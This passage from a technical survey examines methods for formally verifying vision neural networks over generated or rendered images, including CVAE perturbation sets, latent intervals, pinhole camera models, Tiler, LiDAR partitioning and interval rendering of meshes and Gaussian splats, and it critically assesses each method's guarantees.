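Such a set could be a poor match for the real changes, so they define two conditions for judging it. The necessary subset property holds for a pair, with error at most $\delta$, if

$$\exists\, x' \in S(x):\ d(x', \tilde x) \le \delta,$$

where $d$ is a distance between images. In words, the set contains something close to the real changed image. The sufficient likelihood property concerns how often a random draw comes close:

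$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\varepsilon}\big[\,p_\theta(\tilde x)\,\big] \ge \delta, \qquad \theta = g(z,x).$$

Here $p_\varepsilon$ is a distribution over the latent ball, $p_\theta$ is a distribution of images centred on the generated one, and $\delta$ is a minimum likelihood, not an error. If only a tiny part of the ball produces fog, foggy pairs can satisfy the necessary subset property and still have a low likelihood. The low likelihood would matter when drawing random images to train a classifier, but not in a proof, which covers that part of the ball as thoroughly as the rest.

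Wong and Kolter prove that training a CVAE well enough gives both properties. For the necessary subset property, let $e$ be the average squared error when the decoder rebuilds $\tilde x$ from the encoder's distribution, and take a region that holds 90% of that distribution. If every point in the region had an error above $e/0.9$, the overall average would exceed $e$, so some point in the region must have an error of at most $e/0.9$. The rest of the proof uses the KL divergence to bound how far that point can lie from the centre of the prior. The theorem applies only to pairs on which the CVAE reaches the required loss, so the CVAE's quality on new pairs has to be measured.

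Neither property limits what else the set contains, so the set of all possible images would satisfy the necessary subset property with zero error. Wong and Kolter report the largest distance between $\tilde x$ and anything in $S(x)$, but they don't aim for a small value, because a digit rotated left should be far from the same digit rotated right. A large distance can therefore come from either a legitimate rotation or a nonsensical image.

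In their main experiment, they applied 12 kinds of corruption, including snow, blur and JPEG compression, to the CIFAR-10 photographs. The average approximation error on test images was 0.005. If this is a squared error on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, pixel values typically differ by about 0.07, or 18 steps out of 255. The real corrupted image would then lie near $S(x)$ but outside it, and a proof would cover only a nearby generated image. A pixel ball around every generated image could include the real image as well, but its radius would have to be at least 0.07, more than ten times the 0.006 mentioned earlier for robustness results on CIFAR-10.

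To set the radius $\varepsilon$, Wong and Kolter encoded held-out pairs and took the largest distance from the centre of the prior, which was 28. Half of the encodings lay within 3.9, so a few unusual pairs account for most of the range. They prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small. This is safer for a proof because the larger set leaves out fewer of the images the proof should cover, though the extra images can make the proof fail. A smaller radius also removes particular kinds of weather, and nobody can tell which ones from the value of the radius alone. At radius 5, the set still contains all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but no snow, frost or fog.

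### Distance estimates over states and a latent interval

A perturbation set requires a labelled photograph at its centre, so it supports only local proofs. Serrano and colleagues instead use a decoder to generate the image from the state, so the label comes from the state too. Their network estimates a car's distance to a lane marker from a camera image. The state is that distance $d$ and the car's yaw angle $\vartheta$ relative to the marker. They collected 10,000 images in AirSim, a driving simulator, converted them to black and white, shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels, and used them to train both the decoder and the distance estimator.

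In the first experiment, $g$ is a deterministic decoder. For each cell $B$ of states, the property is

$$\forall (d,\vartheta) \in B:\ |f(g(d,\vartheta)) - d| < 0.25\ \text{metres}.$$

The grid had 400 cells, each about 13 centimetres by 0.01 radians. The solver dReal, which handles smooth functions such as the hyperbolic tangent by splitting ranges into smaller boxes, proved the property in 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56, and left 126 undecided. The run took 208 hours. The counterexamples cluster near the line at negative yaw angles and about three metres away from it at positive ones. Because each counterexample consists of a distance and an angle, an engineer can put the car in that position to investigate, or collect more training images there.

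For the second experiment, they cut a gap of random width into the line in about half of the training images. The state does not mention the gap, so a CVAE with one latent variable had to account for it. The property now covers a latent interval as well:

$$\forall (d,\vartheta) \in B,\ \forall z \in Z:\ |f(g(d,\vartheta,z)) - d| < 0.5\ \text{metres}.$$

With $z$ between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, the solver proved 89 of the 242 cells, found counterexamples in 88 and left 65 undecided. The distances in this experiment ran only from 0.75 to 1 metre, so a network that output 0.875 for every image would have passed in every cell. The 88 failures are therefore serious errors, and the 89 proofs are only weak evidence of how well the network estimates distance.

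The latent interval is also narrow. If $z$ follows the usual standard normal distribution, about 8% of its values fall between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. A reader cannot tell from those two numbers how wide a gap the proof allows.

Serrano and colleagues also found that they had to restrict the encoder's capacity to keep the view fixed while $z$ changed. If changing $z$ also moves the line, the distance shown in the image no longer matches the one the property requires, and a correct estimate counts as an error. A renderer avoids this problem because a parameter for worn paint does not affect the camera's position.

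### Directions that should change one thing

One latent direction may mix several visual changes. In the image generator BigGAN, for example, a step along one axis changes both the way a dog faces and whether it is standing. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, use training to try to prevent this mixing. Their framework, GCert, describes a change to an image as a line segment from its latent point $z$ to $z' = z + \delta_{\max}\hat v$, where $\hat v$ is a direction of length 1. They want each direction to change a single visual property, which they call independence, and the property to change gradually along the segment, which they call continuity.

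One can find directions by computing the matrix $J(z)$, which records how strongly each pixel responds to each latent variable. Factorising $J^{\mathsf T}J$ gives perpendicular directions and separates those that alter the image from those that leave it almost unchanged. For a generator of face portraits, about 35 directions altered the image. To alter only the eyes, one can take a direction that affects the eye region and remove the part of it that affects anything else. But perpendicular latent directions do not guarantee separate visual changes. For example, a single direction can produce both grey hair and wrinkles if they go together in the training photographs.

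They define continuity by the condition

$$\tfrac{1}{C}\,\|z - z'\| \;\le\; \ell\big(G(z), G(z')\big) \;\le\; C\,\|z - z'\|$$

for all pairs of latent points, where $\ell$ measures how different two images are in meaning. Nobody can compute $\ell$, so retraining uses a stand-in. It picks two latent points and a third between them, and penalises the generator when the middle image is far from a blend of the outer two. Used alone, this penalty would turn a rotation into a double exposure, so the ordinary training loss has to counteract it.

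Yuan and colleagues argue that these conditions make the segment contain every intermediate version of the image and nothing else. This argument is weaker than the proofs that rely on it, because a path can satisfy the inequality and still distort the digit between its upright and rotated forms. They tested the claim by generating digits along segments, drawing the smallest rectangle around each digit, and checking that the rectangle's rotation, position or size stayed within the intended range. All the checks passed, which is good evidence against overshooting but does not show that every true rotation in the range appears on the segment. They had no ground truth for weather and facial changes.

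Using a line segment as the input set makes exact verification practical. A network whose units only add, multiply and cut off negative values bends the segment at a finite number of points, so a verifier can check every piece. On 100 handwritten digits, the simplest classifier's output stayed the same up to an average rotation of 41.1 degrees. A deeper network trained on altered digits reached 90 degrees, and each analysis took less than four seconds.

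Yuan and colleagues also compare GCert with DeepG, a tool that bounds the value of each pixel over all true rotations of an image. For rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, the average pixel range was 0.120 with DeepG and 0.075 with GCert. They interpret the narrower range as greater precision. Some of the difference surely does come from precision, because DeepG over-approximates, but a generator that missed some rotations would also give narrower ranges.

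For driving, they trained generators to add rain or fog to dashcam pictures and tested whether a steering network kept its decision. The proof succeeded for 96.2% of the images with light fog and 61.7% with heavy fog, defined as a weight of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight does not show how many metres ahead a driver could see, which a road engineer would want to know.

### What a reader can check

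The first decoder of Serrano and colleagues is tiny, but none of its roughly 4,400 weights represents the width of a line. Reading the weights is impractical for larger generators too, so checking a latent set means looking at samples. Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people, who correctly identified 96; the other four were misread or "rubbish". Proving that a classifier gives the intended digit for every generated image would therefore mean proving that it gives the wrong answer for some of these four.

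Samples, like random test runs, can miss rare faults. They also seldom come from the edges of the latent range, although the proof covers those edges. Katz and colleagues noticed the artefacts at the edge of their latent range when they analysed their first verification results.

The training images are more useful to inspect. Fijalkow and Gupta trained two generators on separate halves of a large collection of digits, and every classifier they tested scored nearly the same on both. When they instead added rotated, sheared and shifted digits to the training data, one classifier's score fell from 99.4% to 93.8%. Here the choice of data mattered far more than the particular training run. A reviewer who cannot interpret the weights can still ask where the photographs were taken, in which months, and with which camera.

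Those photographs can also contain things that nobody would have put in a scene program. Fremont and colleagues had to invent parameters for a tyre mark before they could include one. A generator trained on photographs of a busy runway can learn skid marks and worn paint without anybody describing their shapes. But it can learn only what the photographs show. Yuan and colleagues point out that GCert cannot certify a face classifier against opening eyes if every training face has its eyes closed. They found that a few dozen images were enough to add a new kind of change.

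The studies that verify networks over a state have made little use of this advantage. Katz and colleagues trained their generator on X-Plane images, and Serrano and colleagues used AirSim images with gaps they had cut themselves, so a programmer had already specified all the variation. Wong and Kolter made more use of it with a perturbation set for lighting. They trained the generator on photographs of about a thousand real scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions, and it learned how the light changes without a model of any lamp or surface.

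## Proofs that use an explicit camera model and a simple scene

If a scene contains only a few simple shapes, a person can write its image as equations. A verifier can then work out every image that a range of scene parameters produces, without a game engine or a trained generator.

### A pole in a pinhole camera

Take a camera with a focal length of 100 pixels and a thin vertical pole. The pole stands 0.9 to 1.1 metres to the right of the camera's axis and 10 to 12 metres ahead. The projection rule $u = \ell X/Z$ puts the pole furthest left when the offset is smallest and the depth largest, and furthest right in the opposite case:

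$$u_{\min} = \frac{100 \cdot 0.9}{12} = 7.5, \qquad u_{\max} = \frac{100 \cdot 1.1}{10} = 11.$$

The pole therefore appears between 7.5 and 11 pixels to the right of the image's centre. These limits are exact, cover infinitely many positions, and take two divisions to compute.

Colours are harder to handle than positions because they can change abruptly. Suppose the renderer paints the column of pixels containing the pole white and the rest black. Column 9 covers image positions from 9 up to 10. At a depth of 10 metres, moving the pole a fifth of a millimetre, from 0.9999 to 1.0001 metres, turns column 9 from white to black and column 10 from black to white. Many proofs rely on a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input. This renderer has none, because any shift across the boundary between two columns, however small,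 changes both completely.

A verifier can still enclose the images in an interval image, which gives each pixel a range of colours. Here columns 7 to 11 all get the range from black to white. The real scenes produce only five images, each with one white column, but the interval image contains all 32 ways of colouring the five columns black or white, as well as every shade of grey. One of those pictures has no pole, and another has a pole five columns wide. If the network estimates the pole's position, no answer is right for the picture without a pole, and the proof may fail because of it.

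Smaller cells help only up to a point. Halving both ranges gives four cells that each span three columns instead of five. But however small the cells are, some cell will straddle the boundary between two columns, and its interval image will still include a picture with no pole and one with a double pole.

One way to handle the jumps in colour is to let the edge fade from black to white over a short distance, so that pixels change colour gradually. Another is to split the range of positions where the jumps occur. The boundary at 10 pixels corresponds to the line $X = Z/10$ on a map of the ground. If we split the map along this line and the lines for the other pixel boundaries, every position within a region gives the same image, and the verifier only needs to run the network once per region.

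### Tiler: fading edges and 960,000 cells

Yang and Rinard used fading edges in the test scene for their algorithm, Tiler. The scene is a straight, flat road that looks the same along its whole length. In units of about 5 centimetres, each lane is 50 units wide, the painted lines are 4 units wide and the camera is 20 units above the ground. On a scale from 0 to 1, the side lines have brightness 1.0, the centreline 0.7, the road 0.3 and the sky 0. The brightness fades over a strip 2 units wide at the edge of each line. The camera can be up to 40 units (2 metres) to either side of the centreline and can turn up to 60 degrees either way. A small network has to estimate the offset and the angle from a 32-by-32-pixel image.

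Tiler divides the states into 960,000 cells of 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees. For each cell, it computes the range of brightness that each pixel can have and uses these ranges to find the network's possible outputs. It then bounds the error in the cell by comparing those outputs with the true values. The largest of these bounds holds for every image the scene can produce.

That calculation depends on the road being simple. Each pixel takes its brightness from the point where one ray from the camera meets the ground. As the camera moves within a cell, that point sweeps over a patch of road, but only the patch's sideways extent matters because the road doesn't change along its length. The patch's sideways extremes can occur only at the cell's four corners or where the ray points straight across the road. Tiler checks these few points to locate the extremes, then finds the range of brightness between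 them.

Pixels near the horizon get the widest ranges. In the bottom row near the image's centre, a ray meets the road about 8 units ahead, so turning the camera by 0.1 degrees moves the point where they meet by roughly 0.01 units. Just below the horizon, the ray travels 250 units, and the same turn moves that point by 0.44 units, over a fifth of the width of a fading edge.

Yang and Rinard bounded the network's output over these pixel ranges with mixed-integer linear programming, which models each unit as either on or off and finds the true minimum and maximum for the interval image. Each cell needs four calculations, two for each output. The whole run took about 15 hours on 40 processors.

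The proved bounds on the error were 12.66 units (63 centimetres) for the offset and 7.13 degrees for the angle. These are large errors for a vehicle in a lane 2.5 metres wide, but they come from a small part of the state space. The bound on the offset error was below 2.65 units (13 centimetres) across 99% of the space. Yang and Rinard tested individual positions and found actual errors of 9.12 units in the offset and 4.08 degrees in the angle. The true worst offset error is therefore between 9.12 and 12.66 units, and most of the bound reflects a real weakness in the network.

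Some of the remaining gap comes from the impossible pictures in each interval image. Comparing whole ranges widens it slightly, since even a perfect network would get an error bound equal to the width of the cell. Smaller cells reduce both effects but usually increase the total time because there are more of them. Above a width of 0.2, larger cells also increased the total time, because wider pixel ranges allow more of the network's units to be either on or off, which makes each calculation much harder.

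### Cutting the floor where a laser changes target

*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) divides the space of robot positions where the LiDAR image jumps. The robot moves on a flat floor among obstacles with straight sides. It senses them with LiDAR, which sends out laser beams and measures how far each one travels before it hits something. The LiDAR image lists where each beam lands relative to the robot.

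Suppose a wall runs along the line $x = 5$ and one beam leaves the robot at angle $\theta$. From position $(x, y)$, the beam lands at

$$\big(5 - x,\ (5 - x)\tan\theta\big)$$

relative to the robot. If $\theta$ is constant, this formula is affine, which means that it consists of constants plus fixed multiples of the coordinates. It stops applying only when the beam slips past a corner and lands on a different wall, at which point the measured distance can jump.

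To find where a beam switches from one edge to another, the algorithm draws a line from every corner in the direction opposite to each beam, until the line meets an obstacle. When the robot crosses this line, the beam passes the corner. Together with the obstacles' edges, these lines divide the floor into regions in which each beam hits the same edge throughout. A single affine formula then gives the exact LiDAR image at every position in a region, so the region's set of images contains no impossible ones like those in Tiler's boxes.

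The number of regions grows quickly with the number of beams. For obstacles with 12 corners in total, 8 beams gave 137 regions and 298 beams gave 142,487. Computing the larger set of regions took 87 seconds, so this step was not the bottleneck.

Checking whether the robot can get from one region to another in one step takes the most computation. A solver proposes a combination of on and off states for the network's units. With that combination fixed, the network is affine as well, and a second solver checks whether any position in the first region fits the combination and leads to the second region. If none does, the first solver records the conflict and avoids that combination later. A network with 32 units has 4.3 billion combinations, but only 11 were possible in the region tested. In one comparison with a two-layer network of 82 units, a check took 2.6 seconds using conflicts found in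 advance, but had not finished after an hour without them.

Finding those conflicts for one region took between 54 and 216 seconds with a network of about this size. At 100 seconds each, 142,487 regions would take 165 days on one processor. Sun and colleagues timed the stages separately and reported no completed set of safe starting positions. Their method also requires the scanner to keep the same heading. Otherwise, $\tan\theta$ would change with the robot's state and the formula would no longer be affine. The proof assumes the scanner measures without error.

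### A runway camera written as a neural network

A camera model again requires division by depth. Most verifiers handle networks built from ReLUs, units that output $\max(0, x)$, and such networks cannot divide one input by another. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) avoids this problem by describing the state differently.

They describe the view by where the two ends of a runway edge appear in the image, instead of by the aircraft's altitude, distance and pitch. Let $(\zeta_1, \zeta_2)$ be the near end and $(\zeta_3, \zeta_4)$ the far end. They add $\zeta_5 = \zeta_1\zeta_4 - \zeta_2\zeta_3$, which the next step requires. The division by depth is now part of the conversion between the two descriptions, outside the network that draws the image.

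A pixel should turn white if the runway edge crosses one of its four sides. The line from the near end to the far end crosses a given side if two pairs of numbers both have opposite signs, and all four numbers are sums of constant multiples of the $\zeta$ values. To compare signs with ReLUs, Santa Cruz and Shoukry use

$$|a + b| = |a| + |b| \iff a \text{ and } b \text{ have the same sign},$$

with two ReLUs for each absolute value, as in the earlier example of bound propagation. The result is a renderer in the form of a neural network whose weights come from geometry. It needs 68 units per pixel for each line, or 17,408 units for one runway edge in a 16 by 16 image. An ordinary verifier can process this network and the aircraft's controller as one.

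The network Santa Cruz and Shoukry describe cannot produce exactly the same images as the pinhole camera, although they claim it does, because a ReLU network's output changes continuously while a black-and-white pixel jumps between 0 and 1. Exact agreement would need a final step that turns every value into 0 or 1, and the layers they describe don't include one. The proof covers the images this network computes, which may differ from the pinhole images at some positions.

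The test used a landing controller with two layers of 128 units. The controller sets how fast the pitch of a simulated aircraft changes as it flies at 25 metres per second. The aircraft must never enter an unsafe region, specified by a distance of 800 metres, an altitude of 200 metres and a pitch of 1 radian. The method divides the new coordinates into 4,096 cubes and finds that the controller's output can vary by 1.1 radians per second within a cube without making the unsafe region reachable. A verifier then checks that the output in each cube stays within 1.1 radians per second of its value at the centre.

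Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the controller met the requirement and that the verifier took 76 seconds per cube on average. They show run times for 100 random cubes and for cubes 1 to 500; all 4,096 would take about 86 hours at the same speed. The result is weaker than it sounds because the search for unsafe paths covered only 20 steps, which is 2 seconds of flight or 50 metres, far less than a landing. The check also permits very large differences in steering between similar images, since 1.1 radians per second is 63 degrees per second.

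### Known geometry, learned pose estimation

Two of the same researchers later extended the approach from runway edges to any flat sign or marking made of polygons. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) uses the renderer both to train a network and to bound its error. The camera's focal length and resolution and the target's corners determine the parameters of a geometric generative model, so it is not a learned generator despite its name.

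The renderer turns a pixel white if it lies inside a polygon, which it checks by testing whether the pixel is on the same side of all the polygon's edges. A slow-vehicle sign needs 2 polygons with 9 corners, and a set of runway markings needs 19 polygons with 76. The learned part is a second network, the encoder, which estimates the camera's pose (its position and orientation) from the black-and-white image. Its training images all come from the renderer.

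The error bound starts from a grid of poses. Let $\epsilon$ be the encoder's largest error on the grid, and let $\eta$ be the grid's spacing. Any other pose lies within $\eta$ of a grid pose. If the renderer has Lipschitz constant $L_g$ and the encoder $L_e$, moving to the grid pose changes the image by at most $L_g\eta$ and the estimate by at most $L_eL_g\eta$. Adding the distance to the grid pose and the error there gives

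$$\text{error} \le (\delta + \eta)(L_g L_e + 1) + \epsilon.$$

The extra term $\delta$ is the largest distance between two poses that give the same image, and it limits accuracy here as it did in CAMUS.

For the sign, the grid had 1.58 million poses spaced 50 millimetres and 5 degrees apart. The largest position error on the grid was 375.4 millimetres. With $L_g = 1$, $L_e = 0.1651$ and $\delta = 0$, the bound on position error is 433.7 millimetres, and the corresponding bound on rotation is 21.8 degrees. For the runway markings, the bounds are 2,033 millimetres and 31.5 degrees.

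The runway bounds are useless as guarantees. The permitted positions extend 600 millimetres to either side in two directions and from 1,200 to 4,000 millimetres in depth, and rotations go up to 20 degrees. An encoder that ignored the image and always returned the middle of these ranges would be wrong by at most 1,637 millimetres and about 20 degrees. The bounds for the sign are informative, because the same constant answer there could be wrong by 816 millimetres and 45 degrees.

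A more basic problem is that $L_g$ cannot be 1. The images are black and white, so two different images differ by at least one whole pixel. If $L_g$ were 1, poses less than one unit apart would give identical images, and crossing the region in such small steps would show that every pose gives the same image. But Santa Cruz and colleagues found that no two fully visible poses on the grid give the same image. As in the pole example, a pixel changes abruptly as the pose varies, so the renderer has no Lipschitz constant. Setting $\delta = 0$ is also unjustified, since Santa Cruz and colleagues checked it only on the grid and acknowledge elsewhere that poses closer together than the pixels can resolve give the same image.

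The 58-millimetre margin added to the measured error therefore has no valid proof, and the result is only a thorough test at 1.58 million poses. The later checks on synthetic images cannot justify the margin, because they drew their poses from the same grid. A sound margin would have to account for how many pixels can change between a grid pose and nearby poses, which pixel ranges like Tiler's could provide.

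In ordinary use, the encoder's errors were much smaller than its bounds, with a median position error of 57 millimetres for the sign. A classical method that matches the sign's corners reached 3.7 millimetres but gave a usable answer for only 84% of the poses. Some of those answers were wrong by up to 66 degrees because the sign looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees. The encoder avoids this error because the permitted range excludes such turns.

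Unlike the three earlier studies, this one also includes tests on real images. Santa Cruz and colleagues used an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness at each pixel. The rendered corners of the sign lay within about 3 pixels of the corners in the camera's 640-by-480-pixel images. They then recorded 1,320 frames of a runway marking scaled down to 30 by 10 centimetres, with other objects in view. A motion-capture system supplied the true pose.

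To remove the other objects, they divided the poses into 27 cells and, for each cell, erased every pixel that the marking could not cover from any pose in that cell. The 12 frames they show have errors within the stated bounds. These tests varied only three of the six pose parameters, each over a narrow range (20 centimetres for both distances and 0.2 radians for the angle). Each input image was an average of ten frames, converted to black and white and cleaned of small specks. The tests support the renderer's geometry under laboratory conditions but provide little evidence about how it would perform outdoors.

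### What the equations leave out

All of these proofs need a short list of objects with measured shapes. Tiler's calculation of pixel ranges works because the road's brightness varies only from side to side. This would no longer be true if the road had a crack, a patch of wet asphalt or a tree's shadow. The verifier would then have to search the whole patch of ground under each ray, and near the horizon a cell could include most of the texture's range of brightness.

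A moving shadow also adds a scene parameter. Dividing the sun's position into 100 intervals would increase Tiler's 960,000 cells to 96 million, and its running time on the same 40 processors from 15 hours to about two months. The renderers for the runway and the sign don't model light, and only mark each pixel as on or off the shape. Santa Cruz and colleagues allow a limited number of wrong pixels, but their guarantee doesn't cover large obstructions or overall changes in illumination. None of these scenes could have contained the aircraft's shadow that misled TaxiNet.

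The equations also assume an ideal lens, and only measurements of the actual camera can show how far its lens departs from that ideal. Triangle meshes or Gaussian splats (clouds of soft coloured blobs fitted to photographs) can represent more detailed scenes, but the verifier must then bound many surfaces that overlap and hide one another.

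## Bounding a full rendering pipeline

A verifier can follow the rendering program one operation at a time and compute the range of colours each pixel can take as the camera moves. This avoids deriving equations by hand, which nobody can do for a scene with thousands of surfaces that hide one another. Researchers have applied this method to triangle meshes, scenes reconstructed from pictures, and flat drawings with moving parts.

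### Operations that network verifiers lack

Most network verifiers are designed for additions, multiplications by fixed weights, and a few simple functions of one number, such as the ReLU. Renderers use several other operations.

Projection divides by depth, which changes as the camera moves. If a surface may be anywhere from half a metre to 10 metres away, $1/Z$ ranges from 0.1 to 2. If the range of depths includes zero, $1/Z$ is unbounded. Some renderers also invert matrices, which causes the same problem when a matrix is nearly singular. When a renderer sorts surfaces by distance, the order changes suddenly as two surfaces swap places. Pixel values also jump when a surface becomes visible or hidden, as they did with the pole in the pinhole camera. In a texture lookup, the renderer computes a position in a stored picture and copies the colour there, so a verifier that has only bounds on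 the position must search every part of the picture where it might fall.

The verifier can always bound each of these operations safely by letting a pixel have any colour, but it is hard to find bounds tight enough for the proof about the network to succeed.

### Interval images for triangle meshes

In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues avoided bounds by looking for regions within which every camera position gives the same image. Their scenes consist of coloured triangles. Each pixel covers a narrow pyramid of space in front of the camera, and their renderer moves every projected corner of a triangle to the corner of the pixel it falls in. If the camera moves so little that every triangle corner stays in the same pixel's pyramid, the image doesn't change. The verifier can then treat the network as a black box. But a detailed scene has far too many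 of these regions, and the basic algorithm worked on scenes of around 100 triangles.

The next method from Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, replaces exact images with interval images. It generalises the usual program for drawing a mesh, which cuts off whatever lies outside the camera's view, projects each triangle, and fills the pixels inside it by blending the colours at its three corners. The usual program also records each triangle's depth at each pixel and keeps the nearest triangle. The interval version computes a range for every colour and every depth.

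Suppose a red triangle covers a pixel from every camera position in the region, at a depth of 5 to 6 metres, and a blue triangle lies 8 to 9 metres away. The pixel is then always red. If the blue triangle's depth could instead be anything from 5.5 to 9 metres, either triangle might be in front, so the pixel's range must include both colours. The interval image stores a separate range for each colour channel, so the pixel's range also includes purple and black, which no camera position produces.

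Habeeb and colleagues use these images to verify a vehicle that flies through the scene. A network maps each image to a direction such as left, straight or right, a controller converts the direction into a velocity, and the vehicle moves for a fixed period before taking another image. The verifier starts with a box of positions and computes its interval image. It then finds every direction the network could output and moves the box in each of them, which produces a tree of boxes when more than one direction is possible. The vehicle is safe if every branch reaches the target region without touching a triangle.

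A branch that touches a triangle may be a false alarm, since the network might never choose that sequence of directions. To check, the verifier traces the triangle back along the branch to find the starting positions that would lead to the collision, then computes a new interval image for just those positions. If the network can't choose the branch's next direction from any of them, the verifier discards them. If several directions remain possible, it splits the region and tries again. Habeeb and colleagues report that this method proves safety and finds real collisions in scenes with tens of thousands of edges.

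The camera in these proofs always points the same way, so the vehicle can move sideways but cannot turn. This simplifies the calculation because moving a camera without turning it changes the depth of every point by the same amount. It also rules out vehicles such as the taxiing aircraft, which has heading error as one of its two state variables.

### Drawing a scene with Gaussian splats

Gaussian splatting represents a scene with soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, give the first method for bounding the images of such a scene. Each blob, called a Gaussian or a splat, has a centre $\mu$, a 3-by-3 covariance matrix that describes its size, shape and orientation, an opacity $o$ between 0 and 1, and a colour $c$. The renderer computes the colour of a pixel $u$ in four steps:

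1. It converts each splat to coordinates measured from the camera. With camera position $t$ and rotation $R$, the centre becomes $R(\mu - t)$.
2. It projects the splat onto the image, which gives a flat centre $m$, a 2-by-2 covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and a depth $d$.
3. It computes how opaque the splat is at the pixel:

$$a = o\,\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 (u-m)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(u-m)\big).$$

4. It sorts the splats by depth and blends their colours, so that each splat dims the ones behind it:

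$$\text{colour} = \sum_i c_i\,a_i \prod_{j\ \text{in front of}\ i} (1-a_j).$$

The program AbstractSplat takes a range of camera positions and angles and carries it through all four steps. For the ordinary operations, it uses CROWN, an existing bound propagation tool that bounds each value between two linear functions of the input instead of two fixed numbers. For the exponential over some range, the upper function is the straight line joining the ends of the curve, and the lower one can be a tangent. Linear functions keep track of how a value depends on the camera's position. If one splat's depth is $x$ and another's is $x + 1$, subtracting them shows that the difference is always 1. Fixed numbers would give only a range for each depth.

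Li and colleagues use algebra to remove the division by depth. They multiply the distance from the pixel to the splat's centre by the depth squared, and the covariance matrix by the depth to the fourth power. These factors cancel in the formula for $a$, which leaves the matrix inverse and the sort.

### Repairing the inverse and the sort

The textbook inverse of a 2-by-2 matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} p & q\\ r & s\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \frac{1}{ps-qr}\begin{pmatrix} s & -q\\ -r & p\end{pmatrix}.$$

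Suppose $p$ lies between 0.60 and 0.90, $s$ between 0.90 and 1.30, and $q$ and $r$ both between $-0.02$ and $0.02$. The top-left entry of the inverse, $s/(ps-qr)$, then lies between 1.11 and 1.67. Ordinary interval arithmetic gives 0.77 to 2.41, because it allows $s$ to take different values in the numerator and denominator.

AbstractSplat uses a Taylor series instead. It picks a fixed reference matrix $X_0$ in the middle of the range, inverts it exactly, and writes the inverse of any other matrix $X$ in the range as

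$$X^{-1} = X_0^{-1}\big(I + \Delta + \Delta^2 + \dots + \Delta^k\big) + \text{remainder}, \qquad \Delta = -(X - X_0)X_0^{-1}.$$

The sum needs only additions and multiplications. As long as the norm $\|\Delta\|$ is below 1, the remainder is at most

$$\|X_0^{-1}\|\,\frac{\|\Delta\|^{k+1}}{1-\|\Delta\|},$$

and the program widens its bounds by that amount. It uses $k = 8$ by default. If $\|\Delta\|$ is 0.5, the fraction is about 0.004, which is negligible, but at 0.9 it is almost 4. The program therefore splits the camera range when the matrices in it differ too much from the reference.

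For the matrix above, Li and colleagues measure the gap between the upper and lower bounds over all four entries together. The textbook formula gives a gap of 1.22 even with linear bounds, while the series gives 0.70. Random sampling found a gap of 0.66, so the series comes close to the best possible answer. (The paper prints one of the limits as $-0.2$, but the sampled figure fits only $-0.02$.)

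An example from the group's follow-up paper shows the trouble with sorting. Two white splats have opacities of 0.8 and 0.5 at some pixel. Their depths are $x$ and $x + 1$, where $x$ can be anything from $-1$ to 1. The first splat is always in front, so the brightness is $0.8 + 0.2 \cdot 0.5 = 0.9$. But the first depth ranges from $-1$ to 1 and the second from 0 to 2, and because these ranges overlap, a method that bounds each depth separately can't determine which splat is in front. It therefore allows both places in the sorted list to have any opacity from 0.5 to 0.8, and computes a brightness between 0.6 and 1.2, even though white is only 1.

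Li and colleagues replace the sort with a comparison of every pair of splats:

$$\text{colour} = \sum_i c_i\,a_i \prod_j \big(1 - a_j\,\mathbf 1[d_i > d_j]\big).$$

The term $\mathbf 1[d_i > d_j]$ is 1 if splat $j$ is in front of splat $i$ and 0 otherwise. When the camera is fixed, the formula gives exactly the same colour as sorting. When the camera moves, the verifier uses only the difference between the two depths, which here is always 1, so it finds the correct brightness of 0.9. In a test with a red, a green and a blue splat and a camera that can move 0.3 units either way along each axis, sorting gave an upper limit of 0.6526 for the red value of one pixel. Pairwise comparison reduced the limit to 0.575, and the highest value found by sampling was 0.574.

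This repair takes extra computing time, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of splats. It also can't remove real uncertainty. If the camera turns far enough for two splats to swap order, the comparison can be either 0 or 1, and the bounds must allow for both.

### What the bounds cost

Li and colleagues tested scenes with 56,989 to 878,217 splats. The gap in the table below is the distance between the upper and lower limits of a pixel's colour, averaged over the image. A gap of 1.73 would allow every colour from black to white. Lengths are in each scene's own units.

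| Scene | Camera range | Pieces | Image size | Time | Proved gap | Sampled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine trees | ±2, one axis | 10 | 72 × 72 | 4 min | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Pine trees | ±10, one axis | 100 | 72 × 72 | 48 min | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Pine trees | ±10, one axis | 200 | 72 × 72 | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Lego bulldozer | ±0.3 radians, one angle | 60 | 80 × 80 | 138 min | 0.64 | 0.47 |
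| Airport | ±0.5, all three axes | 1 | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Garden | ±0.05, one axis | 1 | 100 × 100 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |

Across all 13 tests, the proved gap was between 1.4 and 20 times the sampled one. Sampling misses some extreme colours, so the true gap is somewhat larger than the sampled one, but the proved and sampled gaps differ by too much for this to explain much of the difference. In 10 of the 13 tests, the bounds allowed at least one pixel to have any colour. The garden result is close to useless because an average gap of 1.10 allows most of the colour range after a tiny movement. Li and colleagues attribute most of the excess to the many multiplications in the blending step, each of which loosens the bounds a little.

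For the pine trees, splitting the camera range into 200 pieces instead of 100 reduced the gap by 13% and took 71% longer. Splitting helps a proof about a network more than these figures show, because Li and colleagues merged the bounds of all the pieces into one image, whereas a verifier can pass each piece's image through the network separately. Splitting becomes impractical when several things vary together. A camera has three coordinates and three angles, and splitting each into 10 parts gives a million pieces, which would take about 290 days at the 25 seconds per piece of the 200-piece test.

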